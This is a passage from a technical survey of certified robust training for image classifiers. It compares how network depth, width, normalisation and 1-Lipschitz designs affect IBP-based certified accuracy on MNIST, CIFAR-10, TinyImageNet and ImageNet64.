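| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

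Standard accuracy falls in every case as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP-R, whose IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide, has the highest certified accuracy, and the tightest network has the lowest. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. Some extra tightness seems useful at both radii, since even COLT, which uses no IBP bounds, ends up about nine times as tight as PGD.

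The size of the box propagated during training matters more for tightness than ε. SABR propagates a box whose radius is a fraction λ of ε, and λ = 1 gives plain IBP. On CNN7 at 2/255, lowering λ improved both standard and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. Plain IBP training makes the network much tighter than a good verifier requires, and the excess tightness lowers accuracy.

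### Deeper and wider networks on CIFAR-10

Deeper networks start with looser bounds before training, so IBP training has to impose more sign agreement on them to compensate. To test the effect, Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, then measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. Accuracy on training images shows how well a network can fit the task, and so whether the bounds may be restricting it.

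Certified accuracy on the training set rose with depth up to seven layers and then dropped, although more layers ought to make fitting easier. Tightness after training fell quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise in tightness as stronger regularisation, meaning that training reduces the bounds in the deepest networks only by giving up much of what the extra layers could compute. The peak in accuracy at seven layers also fits the field's choice of CNN7, but cannot have caused it, because the experiment came years later.

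Increasing width worked better than increasing depth. When CNN7 was trained at 0.5 to 16 times its standard width, training-set certified accuracy rose with each increase, by less each time, while tightness declined gradually. Greater width reduces tightness at initialisation, but training recovers most of the loss. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 400 units per layer lowered the final tightness only from 0.87 to 0.80. Certified accuracy on test images also rises with width in most settings, usually by a percentage point or less for CNN7.

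Mao and colleagues give another reason why width helps. Images have many pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so a network can pass them through a narrow layer without losing information, but the boxes around them grow. In a simple model, they compress data linearly to k dimensions and then reconstruct it. Points come back exactly, but with k = 100 and a very large number of input dimensions, the IBP box comes back about 64 times wider, and even the tightest possible box comes back about 8 times wider. If the layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy the input and the box does not grow. A classifier does not have to reconstruct its input, so this only suggests why a narrow layer can hurt certified training without hurting ordinary training.

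### How far width can help

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes, with only the first layer trained. It proves that if ε is small enough and the network is wide enough, IBP training reaches, with high probability, a point at which IBP certifies every training image. Above a certain ε, the proof gives no guarantee at any width.

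The analysis is valid only if each unit's weights stay close to their initial values. Within that limit, the amount by which training can reduce the loss grows in proportion to the square root of the width. But the initial IBP loss also contains a term that grows with the square root of the width, multiplied by ε. When ε is large enough, extra width increases the initial loss as fast as it increases the possible reduction.

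The limit on ε shrinks with the 2.5th power of the number of pixels and the cube of the number of training images, so it lies far below any radius in a benchmark. Wang and colleagues also trained networks at larger radii to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart on MNIST. At ε = 0.04 the training error was still far from zero at a width of 80,000, the most their graphics card could hold, and at radii above 0.04 the networks did no better than guessing.

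Wang and colleagues show only that extra width does not make IBP training succeed when ε is large and fixed from the first step. Practical recipes raise ε gradually from zero, and they leave the effect of such a schedule to future work. Practical IBP training can still work, since CNN7 certifies more than 93% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3.

### The IBP loss of common architectures

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports the average IBP loss of untrained networks on the CIFAR-10 training set at ε = 24/255, three times the largest radius normally used. The loss was about 11,000 for a five-layer network, 870,000 for CNN7 and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network common in adversarial training. When bounds are this loose, the loss roughly equals the largest lead a wrong class could have under IBP. Two extra layers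 raise it almost 80-fold, and going from CNN7 to PreActResNet18 raises it about 25 billion-fold.

PreActResNet18 also has shortcuts, which add a layer's input to its output, but these are not the main cause. Shi and colleagues calculate that, with their rescaled weights, a shortcut doubles the interval width, and that halving the weights after it removes the doubling. Without that halving, the eight shortcuts of an 18-layer network would contribute a factor of 256, which is negligible here.

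A loss this large makes training difficult. When De Palma and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 with MTL-IBP at ε = 8/255, they had to set the weight on the IBP loss as low as 10⁻¹⁵ unless they raised both the radius and the weight gradually. A weight of 10⁻¹⁵ brings a loss of 10¹⁷ down to 100, but once the loss has fallen to ordinary values, the IBP term has practically no influence. Even with a gradual increase, IBP could certify almost nothing for the resulting network.

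A variant called Exp-IBP raises the attack loss and the IBP loss each to a power, then multiplies them instead of adding them. With an exponent of 0.1 on the IBP loss, 10¹⁷ becomes 50, and the term keeps some influence when the loss is small. In the same setting, Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy with IBP alone. Shi and colleagues got up to 35% from CNN7 at this radius, but they trained for 160 epochs with warm-up and other aids, while De Palma and colleagues trained for 30 without them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from depth.

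### Is depth the problem, or IBP?

The evidence supports the claim that depth hurts IBP training as currently practised, but it does not show that depth hurts certified training in general.

Tightness measures how much precision IBP loses, but other methods can also certify a network. The COLT network in the table above has IBP boxes more than 100 times too wide at 2/255, yet a complete verifier certifies 60.7% of test images on it, compared with 51.3% for the IBP-trained network. A deep network with low tightness could in principle be robust and verifiable too, though branch and bound would have more units to split.

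The preference for width also appears to be specific to IBP. Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that with adversarial training, extra width improves standard accuracy but makes the network less stable under perturbation. De Palma and colleagues' results at ε = 24/255 hint that the preference for shallow networks is specific to IBP too. Measured by AutoAttack, a strong set of standard attacks, Exp-IBP's accuracy rose from 13.7% on PreActResNet18 to 14.5% on CNN7 and 15.3% on the five-layer network. Training against a ten-step PGD attack gave 15.8%, 16.0% and 15.3%, with no clear trend. This evidence is weak because the differences are about the size of the standard deviations and concern adversarial rather than certified accuracy.

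The experiment with 3 to 13 layers is the most direct evidence against depth, but it covers only one dataset, one radius and plain IBP training with IBP certification. At 2/255 plain IBP is among the weakest methods, and the methods that beat it rely far less on tight bounds, so the best depth could be higher for SABR or MTL-IBP with a complete verifier. The theorems do not settle the question either, because the exponential loss applies to random weights, and training changes the weights. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it arbitrarily closely and can be certified with IBP, but the proof does not show that gradient descent can find such a network.

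Training with tighter bounds than IBP's, the obvious way around the problem in deep networks, has mostly failed even on shallow ones. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds make optimisation harder and usually produce worse networks. They can help at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues report that a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its linear bounds to the end of training certifies 56.4% of test images, compared with 52.9% for their improved IBP. This version takes much more computation, and the comparison used CNN7, so it is unknown whether the advantage would grow or vanish in a deeper network.

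## Certified accuracy when the network is changed

Most certified training papers fix the network and vary the method, while fewer experiments vary the network. On CIFAR-10, retraining the same network design with a different random seed usually changes certified accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so smaller differences between single runs mean little.

### Wide-ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet

Before 2020, the linear bounds that CROWN-IBP relies on had to be derived by hand for each type of network, which discouraged comparisons between networks. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library that derives them automatically for almost any architecture. It also made CROWN-IBP practical on datasets with many classes. The original method bounds the correct class's lead over each other class separately, so the computation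 grows with the number of classes. The paper's variant, loss fusion, bounds the training loss directly as a single number.

With these tools they trained CNN7 and three designs from ordinary image classification. A Wide-ResNet has shortcuts and few but wide layers. A ResNeXt also has shortcuts, and it splits the channels of each block into parallel groups. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The versions they trained were shallower than usual. The Wide-ResNet had six convolutions in its blocks, and the ResNeXt for CIFAR-10 had only three blocks.

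A year later Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison without DenseNet. They put batch normalisation after every layer of every network and added their own starting weights and warm-up penalties. Both groups certified with interval bounds alone and reported error rates, which the table converts to certified accuracy in per cent. The results are for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

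| Network | CIFAR-10, 2020, IBP | CIFAR-10, 2020, loss fusion | CIFAR-10, 2021, improved IBP | TinyImageNet, 2020, IBP | TinyImageNet, 2020, loss fusion | TinyImageNet, 2021, improved IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 30.44 | 33.38 | 34.42 | 12.04 | 12.69 | 17.64 |
| Wide-ResNet | 29.96 | 32.23 | 34.09 | 14.85 | 15.86 | 17.25 |
| ResNeXt | 29.59 | 31.75 | 33.09 | 12.30 | 13.05 | 14.22 |
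| DenseNet | 30.41 | 32.43 | not tested | 13.13 | 14.56 | not tested |

In the 2020 results for CIFAR-10, the method mattered more than the network. Replacing plain IBP with loss fusion raised certified accuracy by 2.0 to 2.9 points on every network, while the best and worst networks under loss fusion were 1.6 points apart. On TinyImageNet, the network mattered more. Loss fusion raised certified accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points, but the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy was 3.2 points higher than CNN7's.

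That lead required a lot of computation. On TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet with a widening factor of 10, compared with 4 on CIFAR-10. One epoch took 636 seconds, compared with 163 for CNN7, and training used 39 of the 44 gigabytes of memory on their four graphics cards.

The Wide-ResNet's clear 2020 lead over CNN7 had also disappeared by 2021, after the training recipe changed. Between the two papers, CNN7 gained five points on TinyImageNet and the Wide-ResNet gained 1.4, although Shi and colleagues had made the Wide-ResNet five times smaller to save time. Their new starting weights and penalties explain little of CNN7's gain, because plain IBP on the same fully normalised CNN7 already certified 17.16%. The two papers also differed in input image size, training length and the placement of batch normalisation, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

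On CIFAR-10, the 2021 figures are averages over five runs for CNN7 and three for the others. CNN7 and the Wide-ResNet are effectively tied, with a difference of 0.3 points, or about one standard deviation. ResNeXt is clearly behind. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the order is the same but the differences are clearer: 88.97% for CNN7, 88.24% for the Wide-ResNet and 86.57% for ResNeXt, with standard deviations below 0.2.

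ResNeXt's 3.4-point deficit on TinyImageNet is harder to interpret because the network may have been too narrow. The 2021 version had a bottleneck width of 8 on this dataset, while Xu and colleagues list 32. CNN7 had no advantage in training time here either, as all three networks took between nine and ten and a half hours for 80 epochs.

### Normalisation and activation inside CNN7

Some of the largest effects on certified accuracy come from parts of the network that its name does not mention, such as batch normalisation. Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with both steps of batch normalisation (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), with each step alone and with neither, keeping the rest of their recipe fixed. Certified accuracy was 30.1% with neither step, 31.9% with subtraction only, 32.2% with division only and 34.4% with both. Using both steps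 added 4.3 points, about three times the gap between CNN7 and ResNeXt.

The activation function can matter too. In 2021 Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a ramp, which is flat at both ends instead of only below zero, and let training adjust its shape. In the results Shi and colleagues collected from the literature for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP reaches 33.06% certified accuracy with ReLUs and 34.92% with the ramp. Lyu and colleagues also certified with a tighter method than IBP, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the activation. They trained for 3,200 epochs, while the best ReLU-based CNN7 of Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% in 160.

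### Making CNN7 wider

If added width harms interval bounds less than added depth does, a wider CNN7 should certify more test images. Mao and colleagues tested this by training CNN7 at four times its standard width on MNIST and at twice its standard width on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They trained with IBP, SABR and, in one setting, IBP-R, and certified every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB. Each cell below gives the result at standard width, then at the larger width.

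| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83 → 98.86 | 98.10 → 98.23 | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.99 → 98.99 | 98.20 → 98.32 | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82 → 98.48 | 93.38 → 93.85 | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 | +0.33 |
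| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 → 25.40 | 19.46 → 19.92 | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63 → 28.97 | 21.21 → 21.36 | +0.15 |

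The extra width improves certified accuracy in ten of the eleven comparisons in Mao and colleagues' table, although they write that it does so in all settings. The exception is IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where certified accuracy falls from 34.17% to 33.98%. That drop is smaller than the usual variation between seeds, so it is not evidence that width does harm. Judged against the same variation, many of the gains are weak evidence that width helps, since the median gain is 0.33 points. The better argument for width is that ten of the eleven changes are positive, which would be unlikely if width made no difference.

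The gains from widening the network shrink quickly. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues also trained a half-width CNN7, which reached 18.76% certified accuracy with IBP and 20.54% with SABR. Doubling the width to standard added about 0.7 points with either method, more than the next doubling did.

Gains this small can still change which method looks best. When De Palma and colleagues published MTL-IBP, it certified 63.24% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and SABR's published figure was 62.84%. SABR reaches 63.28% on the double-width network. The 0.4-point gap between the published figures is about what SABR gains from extra width, and about the standard deviation of MTL-IBP between seeds.

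IBP-R shows a larger change. At standard width, SABR beats it on both standard and certified accuracy. At double width, SABR still has the higher certified accuracy (63.28% against 62.03%), but IBP-R has the higher standard accuracy (80.46% against 79.89%). A possible explanation is that methods which use interval bounds only lightly benefit more from width, but this doesn't fit the TinyImageNet results, where plain IBP gained more than SABR.

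Mao and colleagues defend the small gains as similar in size to those from several years of progress in training methods. Their example is MNIST at ε = 0.3, where published certified accuracy rose from 92.98% with CROWN-IBP in 2020 to 93.62% with MTL-IBP in 2023. SABR on the four-times-wider network reached 93.85%. The comparison is fair, but it reflects the benchmark as much as the effect of width. CTBench later certified 93.90% with MTL-IBP at standard width, just by tuning it more carefully. Plain IBP gained 0.09 points from quadrupled width, while CTBench's tuned IBP at standard width is 0.54 points above the standard-width IBP network in the table.

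### Tuning each network separately

Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues gave every network essentially the same training settings. If the best settings differ between networks, this favours whichever network the settings suit. Kaulen and colleagues avoided this by searching for settings separately for each network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tested CNN5, CNN9 and three widths of CNN7 with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Each search used 300 training runs, so each method's combined Pareto front was selected from 1,500 trained networks.

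CNN5, the smallest of these by parameters, has about 91,000 hidden units and 4.3 million parameters, roughly 40% of the units and a quarter of the parameters of the standard CNN7.

Wide CNN7 gave very strong results across the whole range of trade-offs, as Mao and colleagues would have predicted. It did not win everywhere, though, and the exceptions depended on the method:

- **IBP:** one standard CNN7 also reached the front, with a trade-off comparable to those of the wide networks.
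- **CROWN-IBP:** one CNN5 reached the front.
- **SABR:** more than half the front consisted of standard CNN7 networks, especially where certified accuracy was high.
- **MTL-IBP:** three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5 reached the front.

Kaulen and colleagues mention no CNN9 or Narrow CNN7 on any of these fronts. For CNN9, this agrees with the finding that plain IBP training stops benefiting from depth at about seven layers, and extends it to SABR and MTL-IBP, though still on a single dataset and radius.

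The result for SABR is the most surprising, because Mao and colleagues had found that doubling the width improved both of SABR's accuracies at this radius. The verifier may be responsible, since the 300-second limit and the smaller batches of cases that fit in memory may both have disadvantaged the wide network. Kaulen and colleagues also do not make clear whether the standard CNN7 in this comparison had 300 seconds or the 1,000 seconds they used for it elsewhere. If it had 1,000, the comparison favoured it even more.

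Anyone with enough computing time could settle this by certifying the wide networks again with the longer limit. This would need no new training, because 145 trained networks from the fronts have been released, with the accuracies recorded for each (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*).

Individual entries may also be due to luck, because the search trained each configuration only once and a Pareto front keeps the best results, including the lucky ones. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the standard CNN7 configurations from their fronts with three seeds, some were worse than others on both accuracies. The single CNN5 on the MTL-IBP front could easily be due to luck, but the pattern for SABR is less likely to be, since it covers more than half the front.

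### Networks with limited sensitivity

All the networks so far can amplify a small input change, and the verifier has to compute by how much. Another approach is to build a network that cannot amplify changes. A function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input by at most ε never changes any output by more than ε. The ordinary unit 2x − 3y + 0.7 is not 1-Lipschitz, since changing x and y by 0.1 each can change its output by 0.5.

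One way to meet the condition is to replace weighted sums with distances. In 2021 Bohang Zhang and colleagues proposed a unit that compares its inputs with stored values and outputs the largest difference. With inputs 0.5 and 0.3 and stored values 0.1 and 0.4, the differences are 0.4 and 0.1, so the output is 0.4. If each input changes by up to 0.05, the output stays between 0.35 and 0.45. The change remains at most 0.05 through any number of layers of such units, so interval bounds do not widen with depth.

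Certification then takes only one ordinary pass through the network, with no branch and bound. Each class score can change by at most ε, so the correct class's lead over any other class can shrink by at most 2ε. The image is certified if that lead exceeds 2ε (about 0.063 at ε = 8/255) on the unaltered image.

The network is hard to train because the largest difference depends on only one input at a time, so each training step gives no signal for the other inputs. To address this, Zhang and colleagues started with a smoother measure of distance and moved gradually towards the maximum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their network certified 35.10% of test images after 800 epochs, just above the 34.97% of Shi and colleagues' best CNN7. When Shi and colleagues trained Zhang and colleagues' network for only 160 epochs, it certified 31.56%.

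SortNet, from a 2022 paper by Bohang Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, is more flexible. Each unit sorts the differences by size and outputs a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. This keeps the unit 1-Lipschitz but lets it use all its inputs. If all the weight is on the largest difference, the unit matches the earlier one.

SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a standard accuracy of about 55%. The best ReLU networks have certified accuracies between 35% and 36%, at similar or lower standard accuracy, so SortNet's advantage doesn't come simply from trading standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Its lead of about five points is roughly ten times the half-point gap between the best CNN7 of Shi and colleagues and the 35.44% originally published for MTL-IBP.

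SortNet loses this advantage at smaller radii. At 2/255 it certifies about 57%, roughly six points less than SABR on CNN7. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 it certifies about 18%, compared with 26.09% in the original MTL-IBP paper and 30.67% for one of the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues tuned. This is probably because certified training at 8/255 already removes most of a ReLU network's flexibility, so a built-in limit on sensitivity restricts it little further. At small radii, a complete verifier can certify networks that training has restricted only lightly, but the limit on a 1-Lipschitz network cannot be loosened.

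These comparisons change the network, the training and the certificate together, so they don't isolate the effect of the architecture. They do show that results on CNN7 are a poor guide to what certified training in general can achieve at 8/255.

### When the network outweighs the method

The choice of network matters more when the methods being compared are close. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the standard CNN7, SABR's certified accuracy is seven points higher than IBP's, and its standard accuracy is 11 points higher. Doubling the width improves IBP by only a third of a point, so no reasonable widening would make it competitive. The strongest methods are much closer. In the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list, the best MTL-IBP network certifies 64.54% and the best SABR network 64.44%. A change in width or random seed could easily produce a difference that small.

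At 8/255 the network usually matters more than the training method. IBP and SABR are 0.05 points apart on the standard CNN7 in Mao and colleagues' experiments, while width, batch normalisation and the 1-Lipschitz design each change certified accuracy by 0.8 to 5 points in at least one comparison. Progress in training methods has largely stalled at this radius, so trying another network is probably a better use of computing time.

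TinyImageNet shows the opposite trend. In 2020, the available training methods gave similar results on this dataset, and using the Wide-ResNet made a larger difference. Now, on the same CNN7, the best tuned MTL-IBP network has certified accuracy nine percentage points higher than the best tuned IBP network, while doubling the width adds less than half a point for either IBP or SABR. Nobody has yet tested whether MTL-IBP gains more than half a point from a wider network on this dataset.

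## The datasets, from MNIST to 64×64 ImageNet

Certified training papers mostly use the same four datasets, listed here from easiest to hardest: MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64. Each has one or two customary perturbation radii. Whether the network or the training method matters more depends on the dataset.

MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. TinyImageNet, distributed by a Stanford course, has 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet64 has all 1,000 classes and the full training set, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter proposed it in 2017 as an alternative to CIFAR. Even ImageNet64, the hardest of these datasets, has only about a twelfth as many pixels per image as the 224×224 images that ordinary ImageNet classifiers usually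 use.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28×28, grey | 32×32, colour | 64×64, colour | 64×64, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Training images per class | about 6,000 | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,280 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
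| Customary ε | 0.1 and 0.3 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| CNN7 accuracy after ordinary training (%) | 99.50 | 91.27 | 47.96 | no figure |
| Certified accuracy of a constant answer (%) | about 11 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The CNN7 accuracies come from Mao and colleagues. For ImageNet64, the nearest figures are 51.16% for an ordinarily trained Wide-ResNet, from Gowal and colleagues, and 40.30% for an adversarially trained CNN7, from De Palma. The last row gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the same class for every image. Such a classifier is useless but perfectly robust, so a certified accuracy is meaningful only if it is higher.

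The test images for TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are the official validation images. On every dataset, De Palma tuned the training settings on the same images used for the final scores, and lists Gowal and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and CTBench among the earlier work that did the same. Published scores are therefore slightly too high, probably most so for the methods that were tuned the most.

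### Benchmarks that fell out of use

Gowal and colleagues also tested on SVHN, a set of 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers, with ten classes and about 26,000 test images. At ε = 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, IBP certified 62.40% of the test images and the older method of Wong and colleagues certified 62.04%. Neither CTBench nor De Palma uses SVHN. It probably fell out of use because it added little to MNIST, which also shows digits, and CIFAR-10, which has the same image format.

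MNIST results now cover fewer radii too. Gowal and colleagues reported results at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and Shi and colleagues still used 0.4 in 2021, but CTBench keeps only 0.1 and 0.3. The early results also came from networks trained at a larger radius than the one tested. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, trained a network at 0.4 and certified it at 0.3.

No text dataset became part of the standard sequence, although Xu and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers in 2020 on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. They certified the classifiers against replacing up to six words with synonyms. With their linear bounds, a Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, reached 78.5% standard and 77.4% certified accuracy. With plain IBP, certified accuracy was 76.6%. De Palma expects language to pose its own difficulties.

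### What changes from one dataset to the next

A controlled test of scale would enlarge one thing and hold the rest fixed. None of the steps between datasets does this.

| Step | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images per class | All training images | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to CIFAR-10 | ×3.9 | same | ×0.8 | ×0.8 | ÷10 to ÷13 |
| CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | ×4 | ×20 | ÷10 | ×2 | ÷2 or ÷8 |
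| TinyImageNet to ImageNet64 | same | ×5 | ×2.6 | ×12.8 | same |

Moving from MNIST to CIFAR-10 also replaces handwritten digits with photographs. Moving to TinyImageNet changes everything in the table, which should make the task harder in some ways and easier in others.

These changes make scores on different datasets hard to compare. In CTBench, MTL-IBP certifies 64.41% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.73% on TinyImageNet. Most of this drop comes from TinyImageNet being harder to classify, with or without a proof, rather than from certified training coping badly with scale. The accuracy of CNN7 with ordinary training also drops, from 91.27% to 47.96%, so certified accuracy as a share of ordinary accuracy falls only from 71% to 58%.

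Halving ε from 2/255 on CIFAR-10 to 1/255 on TinyImageNet does not clearly make up for the larger images. The corners of the perturbation box lie at a straight-line distance of ε√d from the original image, where d is the number of values in the image. TinyImageNet has four times as many values as CIFAR-10, so √d doubles while ε halves, and the distance is 0.43 for both. But TinyImageNet has more permitted images. At 1/255, each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, which allows up to 3^12288 images, a number with more than 5,800 digits. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 allows up to 5^3072 images, a number with just over 2,100 digits.

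The step from TinyImageNet to ImageNet64 is the closest to a controlled comparison, because image size and radius stay the same and De Palma used nearly the same CNN7 on both. ImageNet64 has five times as many classes, which makes the task harder, and 2.6 times as many training images per class, which should help. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 drops from 47.18% to 40.30% standard accuracy, while the CC-Dist network that learned from it drops more than twice as much, from 43.78% to 28.17%. CNN7 is therefore large enough to classify 40% of ImageNet64 images correctly while resisting many attacks, so its size alone cannot explain why the certified version reaches only 28%. The comparison is imperfect because both kinds of network trained for fewer epochs on ImageNet64.

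Only a comparison of the two radii on the same dataset isolates a single factor. On CIFAR-10, the images, classes and network stay the same when the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255, and the certified accuracy of CTBench's MTL-IBP falls from 64.41% to 35.41%. This comparison measures the effect of the radius, but not the effect of scale.

### Why the radius shrinks

The radii are conventions that later papers have mostly kept so that results remain comparable, but there are good reasons to use smaller radii on harder images.

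Ordinarily trained networks become easier to fool from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet64. Gowal and colleagues attacked such networks with PGD. Their MNIST network still classified 72% of images correctly at ε = 0.1, a change of 25 grey levels. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 13% correctly at 2/255, and their ImageNet64 network classified none correctly at 1/255, a single grey level.

Networks can tolerate large changes to MNIST images partly because the images are almost pure black and white. A first layer that treats every value below 0.5 as black and every value above it as white removes changes of up to 0.3, because a black pixel rises to at most 0.3 and a white one falls to at least 0.7. Photographs also depend on the values in between, and changing every pixel by 0.3 can wipe out most of their detail.

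At radii several times 1/255, certified accuracies on ImageNet64 would also probably be too close to zero to tell methods apart. Even adversarially trained networks classified only 30% of ImageNet64 images correctly under attack at 1/255 in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, compared with 58% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 96% on MNIST at 0.3.

IBP training makes this worse. Mao and colleagues note that critics object to how it restricts the network more strongly as the radius grows. Separating 1,000 classes, many of which look alike, requires a less restricted network than separating ten.

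The radius ε cannot usefully shrink below 1/255. Image files normally store brightness as whole numbers, so 1/255 is the smallest change they can hold, and a proof at a smaller radius would cover no stored image except the original. If the field adopts a harder dataset, it can no longer compensate by reducing ε and will have to accept lower scores or find better methods.

### Many classes and loss fusion

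Researchers first used ImageNet64 for certified training in 2018, two years before TinyImageNet, so they did not take up the datasets in order of difficulty. When Xu and colleagues published certified results on TinyImageNet in 2020, they found no earlier ones to compare with and pointed instead to Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet64 network.

IBP reached 64×64 ImageNet first because one pass bounds all the class scores. Having 1,000 classes only makes the output layer larger. CROWN-IBP works backwards from the output. It writes the margin between the correct class's score and each other class's score as a linear function of the layer below, then rewrites that function layer by layer until it is in terms of the pixels. With K classes, it carries K sets of coefficients through every layer. Xu and colleagues put the computation at K times an ordinary pass, or 10 times on CIFAR-10, 200 times on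 TinyImageNet and 1,000 times on 64×64 ImageNet.

Memory was a tighter limit than training time. On CIFAR-10, training CNN7 this way took 4.7 times as long as ordinary training and used 20.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.4. On TinyImageNet, all four networks that Xu and colleagues tried, including CNN7, ran out of memory on four graphics cards.

Loss fusion removes the factor K by treating the training loss as the network's only output. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals log S, where S is 1 plus the sum of exp(−lead) over all rival classes. CROWN-IBP can bound S directly, with one set of coefficients instead of K.

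The result can also be tighter. Suppose that the correct class leads one rival by 1 + x and another by 1 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Either lead can be 0, but not both at once. The original method bounds each lead separately and puts 0 for both into the loss, so S is at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the loss at most 1.10. Loss fusion replaces each exponential with a straight line that lies above it. For leads between 0 and 2, exp(−lead) is at most 1 − 0.432 × lead, so S ≤ 3 − 0.432 × (1 + x + 1 − x). The x cancels, S is at most 2.135, and the loss is at most 0.76, which is its exact maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that, starting from the same bounds on the leads, the fused bound is never looser than the original one.

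Training CNN7 with loss fusion took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 times as long on TinyImageNet, so the number of classes had little effect on the relative training time. Mao and colleagues use loss fusion for every CROWN-IBP result in CTBench, including on datasets with ten classes.

Having many classes also complicates verification, because the correct class must outscore 999 others on ImageNet64. De Palma's verifier extends the network with a few layers that compute the smallest margin between the correct class's score and any other, then proves that this margin is positive. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, it first drops every class that a quick bound rules out, which keeps the added layers small.

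### Certified results on ImageNet64

Every result below is for ε = 1/255. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are means of six runs, and the others are single published results.

| Year | Method | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | Wide-ResNet | 15.96 | 6.13 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Wide-ResNet | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 1-Lipschitz network | 14.79 | 9.54 |
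| 2023 | SABR | CNN7 | 20.33 | 12.39 |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | CNN7 | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| 2026 | CC-IBP | CNN7, wider last hidden layer | 26.41 | 13.56 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | CNN7, wider last hidden layer | 28.62 | 14.12 |

The 2018 result comes from Gowal and colleagues' Wide-ResNet with 1.8 million hidden units, which they certified with interval bounds alone. They reported a verified error of 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. They described it as the largest network verified beyond trivial bounds, but acknowledged that its accuracy was poor compared with that of ordinary classifiers. Under attack, it correctly classified 9.12% of the 10,000 validation images, so its true robust accuracy lies between 6.13% and 9.12%.

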